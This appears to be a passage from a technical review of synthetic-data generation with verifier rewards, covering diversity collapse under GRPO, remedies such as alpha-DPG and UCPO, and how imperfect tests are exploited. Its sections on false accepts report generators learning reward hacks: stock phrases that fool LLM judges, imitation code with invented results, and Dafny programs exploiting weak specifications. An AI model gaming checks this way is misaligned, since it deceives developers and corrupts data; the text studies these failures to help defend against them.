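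Staying close to the filtered distribution lowers the pass rate here. The bigram model with the lowest forward KL from that distribution passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base generator.

The bigram restriction explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model that always passes can cover three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222, but no more, because each middle token must always lead to the same last token. If it produced those three in the base generator's proportions, it would pass just as often as a model that only produced 000, and its KL penalty would be lower. It would therefore score higher on the penalised objective at any β, and its total variation distance would be about 0.49. So the restriction accounts for the loss of six of the nine sequences, but the drop from three to one must come from how training proceeded.

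Dymetman found the same problem in a model without the restriction. The model could represent the filtered distribution exactly, but training still collapsed when λ was large. The collapse was much less severe when training started from a solution for a moderate λ, which suggests lowering β gradually.

The general claim is that a small β drives a limited model towards a few outputs. Dymetman describes this as a qualitative prediction. It is not a theorem, because it combines an exact formula with observations about what language models can easily represent, and a toy example can illustrate it but not prove it.

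### Success over many attempts

The usual evidence for lost variety in language models comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. Pass@1 is the ordinary acceptance rate. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base generator solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes the rates to 90% and 0.01%, the average pass@1 rises to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to about 3%.

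Kruszewski and colleagues found this pattern in their theorem-proving experiment, which used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO raised pass@1 by about 15 points but lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%, or 11 fewer theorems. The base model already solved more theorems when each model had 16 attempts at each. The trained model also used a narrower range of existing lemmas, and it produced the same proof in all 16 attempts at one theorem.

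This run had no KL penalty, so it fits the account of a growing lead but is a weaker test of Dymetman's prediction about a small β. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 limited the gain in pass@1 but kept pass@256 at 87.0%, slightly above the base model's.

Pass@k can understate the loss of variety in synthetic data. If a generator went from producing ten different correct proofs of each theorem to producing only one, its pass@k would remain perfect, but a dataset made from its output would be far more repetitive.

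### The dispute over how general the loss is

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that pass@k at large k can fall below the base model's across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. They took this as evidence that training on pass/fail rewards adds no reasoning ability that the base model lacked. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar argument, that without outside help such training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for this kind of training.)

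The loss is not universal. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics with GRPO and tested them on seven benchmarks, allowing 8 to 64 attempts per problem. The average score fell from 55.1% to 51.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rose from 65.4% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Qwen model still did worse on the hardest problems, solving about two fewer out of 30 on each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, but its gains on easier benchmarks were larger. The choice of problems can therefore affect whether a study finds a loss.

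*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion that training adds nothing new. It tracked individual problems through training and found that some problems the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable. Other problems became unsolvable at the same time and increasingly offset these gains, so total pass@256 can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on prompts with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on prompts with more successes could lower it.

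The result also suggests that developers should stop training on a prompt once the generator passes it reliably. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* partly disagrees, arguing that concentrating on the most likely answers helps on easy prompts and hurts only on borderline ones. That may be true for accuracy, but a developer who wants varied synthetic data needs variety on easy prompts too.

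### α-divergence training

One way to keep more variety is to aim for the filtered distribution directly. Kruszewski and colleagues do this with a method called α-DPG, which minimises an α-divergence. This is a family of measures that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. (This α has nothing to do with the significance level in Chameleon's quality test.)

In place of 1 or 0, each answer x gets the reward

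(f(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1,

where f is the filtered distribution and π is the generator in training. A wrong answer always gets −1, because f(x) is zero. A passing answer gets more if the generator produces it less often than the filtered distribution would.

At a pass rate of 90%, the generator from the earlier table gives the common answer 85% of the time and the rare one 5%. With α = 0.25, the common answer gets −0.04 and the rare one 1.83, so training pushes strongly towards the rare answer. With α = 0.999, both get almost exactly zero and only wrong answers get values far from zero, which is nearly the same as an ordinary pass/fail reward.

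The method needs an estimate of A, the base generator's acceptance rate for each prompt, because f(x) = q(x)/A for passing answers. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from the same four answers they used for training, and found no clear advantage in using 128 separate samples. They capped the rewards at 10 because training without a cap was unstable when α was 0.5 or lower.

| Training on Lean proofs | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
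|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

With α = 0.25, the acceptance rate is 8 points lower than with GRPO, and pass@256 is 7.5 points higher. A pipeline using that model would need about 13% more attempts per accepted proof, which seems worthwhile if variety matters.

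At α = 0.96, pass@1 was nearly the same as GRPO's and pass@256 was 5 points higher, but some of that gain is probably luck, because pass@256 was 84.5% at α = 0.95 and 81.5% at 0.97. Each theorem accounts for half a point, and α = 0.25 beat the base model by four theorems. A simpler remedy, which changes GRPO to reinforce unlikely proofs more strongly, reached 67.7% pass@1 and 86.0% pass@256, about the same as α = 0.9. All these results come from one base model and one task.

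### Forward-KL penalties

Another remedy keeps the pass/fail reward but replaces the usual reverse-KL penalty, KL(π, q), with the forward-KL penalty, KL(q, π). The forward penalty grows when the generator stops producing outputs that the base generator produces.

Li and colleagues apply the forward KL penalty only to easy prompts. They first sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model. For Llama, a prompt counts as easy if at least six answers pass. They train on the remaining prompts using policy gradient with no penalty. On the easy prompts they use no reward, only a penalty calculated from stored correct answers, which is in effect fine-tuning on accepted samples. A second version replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

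Llama was trained to write database queries on the Bird benchmark and also tested on a second one, Spider. "One answer" in the table is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training | Bird, one answer (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, one answer (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
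| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL, easy prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon, easy prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL at preserving pass@16. It did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger still when the query-writing models were tested on mathematics. The average math score over several attempts per problem was 60.4% for the base model, 61.0% with forward KL, 52.4% with GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL.

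Applying the Jensen–Shannon penalty only to easy prompts didn't reduce accuracy compared with GRPO, but it didn't restore the base model's pass@16 on either benchmark. Applying it to all prompts restored pass@16 on Bird, but one-answer accuracy was 5.4 points lower than with the easy-prompt version and 1.1 points lower than with GRPO.

Lambert concludes that reinforcement learning, which uses reverse KL, preserves a model's earlier knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning, which uses forward KL. This appears to contradict Li and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible because the forward KL targets differ. Forward KL preserves whatever the target distribution contains. Li and colleagues use the base model's own answers as the target, so forward KL preserves that model's abilities. Fine-tuning on new data pulls the model towards that data and can draw probability away from everything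 else.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better, but it measured the divergence from a modified copy of the current generator rather than from the base model.

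Variety can collapse even under a forward KL penalty, which keeps the share of weaker strategies above zero but can let it become very small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers a generator that chooses between strategies with different average rewards. If the best strategy's average reward is at least Δ higher than any other's, and its share in the base generator is b, the other strategies together keep a share of at most β(1 − b)/Δ, where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one way of solving a problem passes 90% of the time and the others at most 60%, and the base generator uses the best one 40% of the time. With β = 0.01, the others' combined share falls from 60% to at most 0.01 × 0.6/0.3, or 2%.

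### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

Lochab and colleagues instead designed their method, UCPO, to train a generator that always passes and gives every correct answer the same probability. They argue that this is the safest choice if some correct answers might later stop working. If two of ten equally likely answers become unusable, the generator still succeeds 80% of the time, whereas one that relied on a single answer might fail every time.

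The objective for each prompt is

ln(pass rate) − τ KL(u, c),

where u is the uniform distribution over correct answers, c is the generator's distribution over the correct answers alone, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, UCPO keeps the total weight that GRPO gives to the passing answers in a group, but divides it differently. A share of 1 − τ goes to all of them equally, and the rest goes to each in proportion to 1/π(x).

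Suppose four answers in a group pass. Three are copies of an answer with a probability of 0.85, and the fourth has a probability of 0.05. GRPO gives each of the four a quarter of the weight. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives 15% to each copy of the common answer and 55% to the rare one.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The averages were as follows:

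| Model | GRPO, pass@1 (%) | UCPO, pass@1 (%) | GRPO, pass@64 (%) | UCPO, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. The smallest model lost 2 points of acceptance rate, and the larger two lost almost nothing. The correct solutions also became more varied. On average, the share of a solution's mathematical expressions that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem rose from 18% to 22%. The comparison doesn't include the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether UCPO recovered all the variety that GRPO lost. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a simpler method that gives a bonus for uncertainty did nearly as well, with a pass@64 of 83.1%, though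 its pass@1 was about a point lower.

Lochab and colleagues also claim that a small enough bonus for entropy over all outputs would have the same ideal solution as UCPO. That isn't quite right, because such a bonus always leaves some probability on wrong answers. With ten correct outputs, a million wrong ones and a bonus weight of 0.1, the best solution would pass only 18% of the time. This supports their decision to apply the penalty only among correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related correction that divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it.

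A uniform target does not suit every data pipeline. In the two-answer example, it would give each correct answer a probability of 0.5, although the base generator preferred one of them four to one. Its reverse KL from the filtered distribution would be 0.22 nats, the same as if the generator always gave the common answer. This hardly matters for mathematics, where any correct proof will do, but in a collection of street photographs, making every acceptable image equally likely would overrepresent scenes that are rare in real life. Because UCPO gives the most weight to unlikely answers that pass, it would also amplify any unlikely answer that the test passes by mistake.

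## How optimisation exploits errors in the tests

Every acceptance test passes some bad samples and rejects some good ones. A bandit or a training algorithm responds to those errors, because a passing sample earns the same reward whether it is good or bad.

### The error formula

Let g be the share of an arm's samples that are good, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate. Good samples that pass make up Tg of the total, and bad samples that pass make up F(1 − g), so

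expected reward = Tg + F(1 − g) = F + (T − F)g.

If every arm has the same T and F, and T is larger than F, the arm with the highest share of good samples still has the highest average reward, but the errors narrow the gaps between arms. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, arms with g = 0.8 and g = 0.6 have average rewards of 0.76 and 0.62, a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.20. A bandit then needs about twice as many samples to tell them apart as it would with error-free tests. If T equals F, a pass carries no information, and if T is smaller than F, the ranking reverses.

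When F differs between arms, the bandit can prefer the worse one:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good samples, g | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| True acceptance rate, T | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False acceptance rate, F | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Good samples accepted, per 100 generated | 76 | 38 |
| Bad samples accepted, per 100 generated | 1 | 42 |
| Acceptance rate | 77% | 80% |
| Share of accepted samples that are good | 99% | 48% |

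With enough data, the bandit picks arm 2, which supplies half as many good samples and 42 times as many bad ones. Its choice would be close to random after a few dozen attempts per arm, because a three-point difference is too small to detect.

T is larger than F in both arms, so a pass is evidence that a sample is good whichever arm it came from. The ranking still fails, because arm 2 ranks above arm 1 once arm 2's F exceeds 0.65. An overall error rate would not reveal the problem. If a developer pooled equal numbers of samples from both arms, T would be 0.95 and F about 0.54, and the test would look noisy but usable.

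Something similar could have happened in Chameleon, where raters saw generated images 25 to a page. If one kind of guide tended to cause flaws too small to notice at that size, its arm would have a higher F. The published acceptance rates can't show whether this happened, since they don't separate good images from bad ones that passed.

### Measured errors in a text-to-SQL filter

Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026), in *FALCON*, describe a pipeline that generates questions in plain language, each paired with a database query in SQL. A pair is bad if the query doesn't match the question. They compared four filters on 181 pairs that people had labelled, of which 153 were good and 28 bad. The counts below follow from their percentages:

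| Filter | Good pairs accepted | Bad pairs accepted | T − F | Bad share of accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to score the match | 142 of 153 | 8 of 28 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Large language model as judge | 146 of 153 | 20 of 28 | 0.24 | 12% |
| Large model tries to reproduce the query | 15 of 153 | 2 of 28 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Fine-tuned generator tries to reproduce the query | 6 of 153 | 0 of 28 | 0.04 | 0% |

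The trained filter rejects 71% of bad pairs (its specificity), so F is 0.29. Lee and colleagues report that it reduces bad pairs from 16% to 4%. The eight bad pairs that remain are 4% of all 181 pairs, but 5% of the 150 that the filter accepts.

That figure is low mainly because 84% of the pairs were good before filtering. If only 40% had been good, 32% of the pairs that passed the same filter would have been bad. The estimate of F is also rough because it is based on 28 bad pairs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.47.

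The language-model judge has almost the same error rates as arm 2 in the example, with T = 0.95 and F = 0.71. The last two filters accept few bad pairs, but they also reject nearly all the good ones. The third filter would be close to random as a reward.

### Repeated sampling fills up with false accepts

A pipeline can exploit a test's errors without any learning, just by retrying until a sample passes. Suppose it does this for each of 100 prompts. The generator produces good samples 80% of the time for half of the prompts, and only 1% of the time for the other half. The test has T = 0.95 and F = 0.05 for every prompt.

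| Maximum attempts per prompt | Prompts with an accepted sample | Bad share of accepted samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 7% |
| 10 | 73 | 27% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 43% |

An accepted sample for a hard prompt has an 84% chance of being bad, whether it comes on the first attempt or the thousandth, but more attempts bring more hard prompts into the dataset. F would have to be about 0.001 for 90% of the accepted samples on hard prompts to be good.

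This is a drawback of the quotas described earlier, because the pipeline may fill a hard category's quota largely with false accepts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on two sets of programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their acceptance test was each task's original unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs. They then used a much larger hidden set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong.

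Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Many of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, even with unlimited attempts. Wrong programs that passed were also less readable than correct ones and followed naming rules less often.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false accept a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The models are from 2024 and earlier. Stronger ones would solve more of these tasks at the first attempt, but the same arithmetic applies wherever good samples are rarer than false accepts.

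### Random errors in training

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that when optimisation continues against a learned reward that gives graded scores, the score can keep rising while true performance falls, an effect known as overoptimisation. More recent work examines pass-or-fail rewards, where the effect of an error depends on whether the generator can learn to trigger it.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) treat the kinds of answer a language model can give as the arms of a bandit and derive how GRPO changes the share of bad answers over time. The speed of change is proportional to (T − F)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. The share falls towards zero if T is larger than F, but bad answers take over if T is smaller. The researchers found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and flipped rewards at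 random. In their analysis every bad answer has the same F, which is the harmless case in the formula above.

Even then, the model's accuracy doesn't depend only on T − F. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that with T − F fixed at 0.3, the model in those experiments reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false accepts. It reached 20.8% with a clean reward.

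Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 Python problems and scored it on 90 others with the real unit tests. During training, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to one problem. This reverses the group's training signal, so if it happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60% of it when p = 0.2.

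When errors affected whole groups, the final score stayed within one point of clean training (0.890) at error rates up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. Larger losses are possible, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Errors that affected individual answers did more harm, with best scores of about 0.86 at a 10% error rate, against 0.89 when the same share of whole groups was wrong.

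Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each from a single run. The smaller judge makes more errors, and its errors are also not random. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences on the score.

The share of wrong reference answers that training can tolerate varies with the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With 30% of the answers wrong, most models performed close to how they did with clean training. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but other combinations of model and subject got worse at 50%. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly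 under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong reference answer does active harm only if the generator sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise no sample matches it, so training has nothing to reinforce.

### Errors that a generator can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of error to a perfect test to see the effect of each. Models trained to add and subtract decimal numbers went from about 20% of answers correct to about 90% with the perfect test.

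False rejections mostly delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the test rejected every answer in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic. This improvement is less reassuring for synthetic data, because a developer who wanted English examples would have received something else.

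False accepts did more damage. In one experiment the test also passed wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps nearly every answer passed, and improvement stalled. In two others the test passed any answer containing a particular word. The first word usually opens a polite reply, and the model added it to mostly correct working. The second is associated with computer code, and the model began to write imitation code with invented results. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect test, 64.3% with the first word and 0.6% with the second.

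To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues took all the answers that contained a given phrase and calculated how much better or worse than average a perfect test would have scored them. They call this the phrase's conditional advantage. Together with how common the phrase was before training, it largely accounted for the outcome:

| | Phrase goes with correct answers | Phrase goes with wrong answers |
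|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | Phrase can spread, and accuracy stalls | Phrase usually dies out |

The test's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well training will go. Halving the range of wrong answers that the test accepted, by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer, lowered the initial error rate F but made training go worse. A likely reason is that the one-sided range rewarded the models for consistently guessing too high or too low.

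The two-arm problem also arises when the arms are kinds of answer. A pattern that appears in 1% of bad samples and always passes the tests adds only one percentage point to F, but training can make it the most common output.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges already have flaws of this kind. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. The generator had stopped solving problems and was writing stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge marked as correct even though it had the reference answer.

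They then tried ten empty or formulaic answers on a range of judges. On one benchmark of questions from many subjects, the general-purpose judges accepted the most successful of the ten between 3% and 80% of the time, depending on the judge. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting these answers. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones vary just as much. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen judges released in 2026 with 14 such answers. One judge accepted a single empty answer on 85% of problems, while the other accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5%.

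To predict which flaw a generator would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the generator produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it. They call this product the pattern's exposure. If a training step uses 256 answers, 4% of them follow some pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the judge rewards the pattern about six times per step.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator against seven judges in 36 runs. The generator exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. One judge was more accurate than another on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate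 judge accepted the relevant patterns more often.

The generator exploited the vulnerable judges only on hard problems. Training reinforces a pattern only if it passes more often than the generator's average answer. On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, so many patterns passed more often than average. On easy problems they accepted more than 60%, so fewer did, and GRPO gave each accepted fake a much smaller training signal. A bad test is therefore riskiest where good samples are rare, and a generator that often produces good samples is partly protected.

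These runs don't show how often the problem arises naturally. The model produced such patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data. In three runs without this addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

### A sound checker with weak specifications

A test that checks its rule without error can still accept bad samples if the rule is too weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a specification of what it must do and a checker tries to prove that the program meets it. The reward was 1 if the proof succeeded, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off the checker also got 0.

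The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read the outputs logged for five of those tasks and found two problems. Some specifications required too little, for example only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Others contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Each time, the checker was right that the program met its specification, so F was zero relative to the specification but not relative to what the task's author wanted.

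Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the gain was real. But the logged outputs became short and repetitive early in training, which suggests the model found these shortcuts well before the reward peaked.

Tan then used a language model to rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection, and kept the 1,149 that had reasonably faithful specifications, did not give too much away and were not trivial. On these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The new tasks were also harder, which confounds the comparison with the earlier ones. A later version, which let the model see the checker's error messages and try again, raised the share of tasks with a proof from 9.7% to 31.1%.

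### Independent tests and audits

Developers have several defences against exploitable false accepts, but there is limited evidence that these defences work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried one during training, each on one task or a few models.

One defence is a second test that is never used as a reward. Stroebl and colleagues used hidden unit tests this way, and they note that the errors would have been invisible if the same tests had both selected and scored the programs. New prompts alone are not enough. In the Dafny study, the held-out tasks went through the same checker as the training tasks, so their scores rose along with the training reward.

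The second test also needs different weaknesses from the first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which generators trained against one set of reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. The held-out test also becomes a weak form of reward if a developer repeatedly picks the model that does best on it.

Trusted tests are often too expensive to run on every sample, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one on only some training steps. Using it every ten steps was enough to get past the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct working, so F still rose to nearly 1 on the faulty test. A developer who then used that test as a filter would accept almost everything.

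In an audit, people check a random selection of accepted samples. In the two-arm example, 20 accepted samples from each arm would usually be enough to show the difference, since about 20 would be good from arm 1 and 9 or 10 from arm 2. Multiplying each arm's acceptance rate by its audited share of good samples gives the share of all its generated samples that are both good and accepted. This is 0.76 for arm 1 and 0.38 for arm 2, which ranks the arms correctly. An audit that mixed the two arms would reveal a problem but not which arm it came from.

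Detecting rare failures requires larger audits. If 300 randomly chosen samples contain no bad ones, the share of bad samples is probably below 1%, but an exploit that has only begun to spread can be rarer than that. Audits of accepted samples also can't reveal good samples that the test rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct.

Comparing two automated tests can help people choose which examples to inspect. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates computer tasks, each with a program that checks whether an AI agent completed it. The researchers compare the pass rates from that program and from a reward model, and inspect tasks by hand where the two differ widely. This finds errors that only one of the tests makes. A random audit is still necessary for errors that both tests make, and it works only if the auditors can see the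 flaw. Lee and colleagues had four people each score 100 examples for every generator they used, and the average scores for how well the question matched the query were between 0.93 and 0.95.

### Combining, stopping and renewing

Requiring a sample to pass several tests lowers F if the tests make different errors. Suppose a second test has T = 0.95 and F = 0.3 for both arms, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Samples from arm 1 then pass both tests 72% of the time and samples from arm 2 only 49%, so the bandit picks arm 1. But if the bad samples from arm 2 that pass the first test also pass the second, arm 2's samples still pass both about 78% of the time, and the bandit picks arm 2.

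Judges built from similar models tend to share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together were equivalent to about two independent votes. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably stop a judge from accepting empty answers. A program that checks facts and a panel of people who look for visible flaws are more likely to make different errors, but only testing both on known bad samples can confirm this.

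Early stopping ends the optimisation before exploitation takes over, but it needs a measure that the generator hasn't learned to fool. In the Dafny study, the held-out reward peaked at step 430 and fell by step 500, but stopping at the peak would have kept a model that already relied on weak specifications. Other signs can help, such as those in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues, where answers suddenly became very short and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. Early stopping doesn't help with the two-arm bandit, because arm 2 has the higher expected reward from the first sample.

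The last option is to repair or replace the test when someone finds a flaw. Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers on the same multi-subject benchmark, and the smaller one agreed with human verdicts about as well as the best alternatives. The researchers did not test these judges as rewards in a new training run.

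Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a retrained judge in training. The retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original, but a new search still found short inputs that it accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Blocking a single flaw may achieve little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a generator had exploited, the generator started exploiting another 10 or 20 steps later.

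A new test also makes the bandit's counts out of date. If arm 2 has a long record, the bandit may keep choosing it for some time, unless the pipeline has stored all samples, including the rejected ones, and can run the new test on them.

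## Checking and correcting the accepted set as a whole

Each of Chameleon's two tests takes a single image as input, so neither can detect duplicates. If a generator makes one typical, realistic portrait and repeats it 999 times, all 1,000 copies pass both tests, and the acceptance rate is 100% even though the dataset contains only one face.

A rule that accepts or rejects images one at a time can still preserve a distribution. Exact rejection sampling does so because the chance of keeping an image depends on how often the generator makes it, so a portrait that appears too often has a low chance of being kept. Chameleon's raters and support vector machine have no information about how often the generator makes an image.

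The conformal cut-off also leaves the accepted set as a whole unchecked, because its guarantee covers only the number of poor samples accepted for each input. Wu and colleagues warn that an unsuitable quality measure can distort the training distribution. For instance, measuring quality by similarity to the original example favours near-copies over new examples from the wider distribution.

### Chameleon's disclaimer and its theorem

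In the 2024 preprint, Erfanian and colleagues wrote that the system used a rejection sampling approach so that generated images would follow the underlying distribution. In the published version, they said that this was not guaranteed. They recommended also measuring the KL divergence of the whole generated set from the original data and, if it exceeds a chosen limit, removing some of the images and generating new ones.

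For that check, a developer can't compute the KL divergence directly from two collections of photographs. The collections have no image in common, so comparing how often each image occurs gives an infinite divergence. The developer has to sort the images into kinds first, as in the street example, or use a different measure.

The published version also added Theorem 3, the theorem on random guides mentioned earlier. Under this theorem, if the density of real images, p(x), and the density of generated images, q(x), differ by less than ε at every x, the expected KL divergence between them is at most ε. The paper refers readers to a technical report for its proofs, but the February 2024 version of that report contains neither this theorem nor a proof of it.

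As stated, the bound is false. KL(source, generated) can be infinite, as explained earlier, and KL(generated, source) can also exceed ε. Suppose images vary only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Real images are spread evenly, so their density is 0.001 everywhere. The generator makes only images in the darker half, also spread evenly, so their density is 0.002 there and zero elsewhere. The two densities differ by 0.001 at every point, so the assumption holds with ε = 0.0011. But KL(generated, source) is ln 2, or 0.69, which is about 630 times ε.

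Part of the problem is that the gap in density depends on the units. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the same two sets of images would have densities of 1 and 2, and the gap would be 1 instead of 0.001. The KL divergence doesn't change with the scale, so a small gap in density doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence.

Limiting the ratio p(x)/q(x) would also limit KL(source, generated). If p(x) is never more than e^ε times q(x), then ln(p(x)/q(x)) is at most ε everywhere, and so is its average, which is the KL. This is a much stronger assumption. For a small ε, it requires the generator to make every kind of image almost as often as it occurs in the source, so the generator can't drop even rare kinds.

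The theorem also conflicts with the purpose of the system, which generates images only of groups that the dataset has too few of. In the portrait dataset, those groups make up 128 of the 661 images. KL(generated, source) is therefore at least ln(661/128), or 1.64, even if every generated portrait is perfect.

### What should match when groups are added on purpose

A developer who adds groups wants different group shares but similar content within each group. Call the group g and everything else in the image c, including the setting, pose and lighting. The target then has group shares t(g), which the developer chooses, and content p(c|g), which comes from real images of that group. If the accepted set has shares r(g) and content r(c|g), the divergence splits into two parts:

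KL(target, accepted) = KL(t, r) + Σ t(g) × KL(p(c|g), r(c|g)).

The first part measures errors in the group shares, which a quota for each group reduces to zero. The sum measures how far the content within the groups has drifted, which quotas don't control.

Suppose 60% of the real photographs of a group are indoors and 40% outdoors, and the generator matches this exactly. If the quality test passes 90% of the indoor images and 45% of the outdoor ones, 75% of the accepted images are indoors. The group has as many images as the developer asked for, but the KL divergence within it is 0.05.

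Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) make a similar criticism of fairness measures for generative models. A generator can produce every group equally often and still model some much worse than others. They propose requiring comparable quality in every group, measured with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL divergence.

A group's own photographs are not always the best reference for its content. The portrait dataset has 27 Middle Eastern men and 6 Middle Eastern women, while 40% of all its portraits show women. Copying the group's balance would mean adding four or five men for every woman, which the developer probably doesn't want. Chameleon's random guides take their backgrounds from the whole dataset, regardless of the new person's group. That seems sensible for features of the photography, such as framing and lighting. If a group has enough photographs of its own,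 they are the better reference for features of the people themselves.

### Four tests for whole sets

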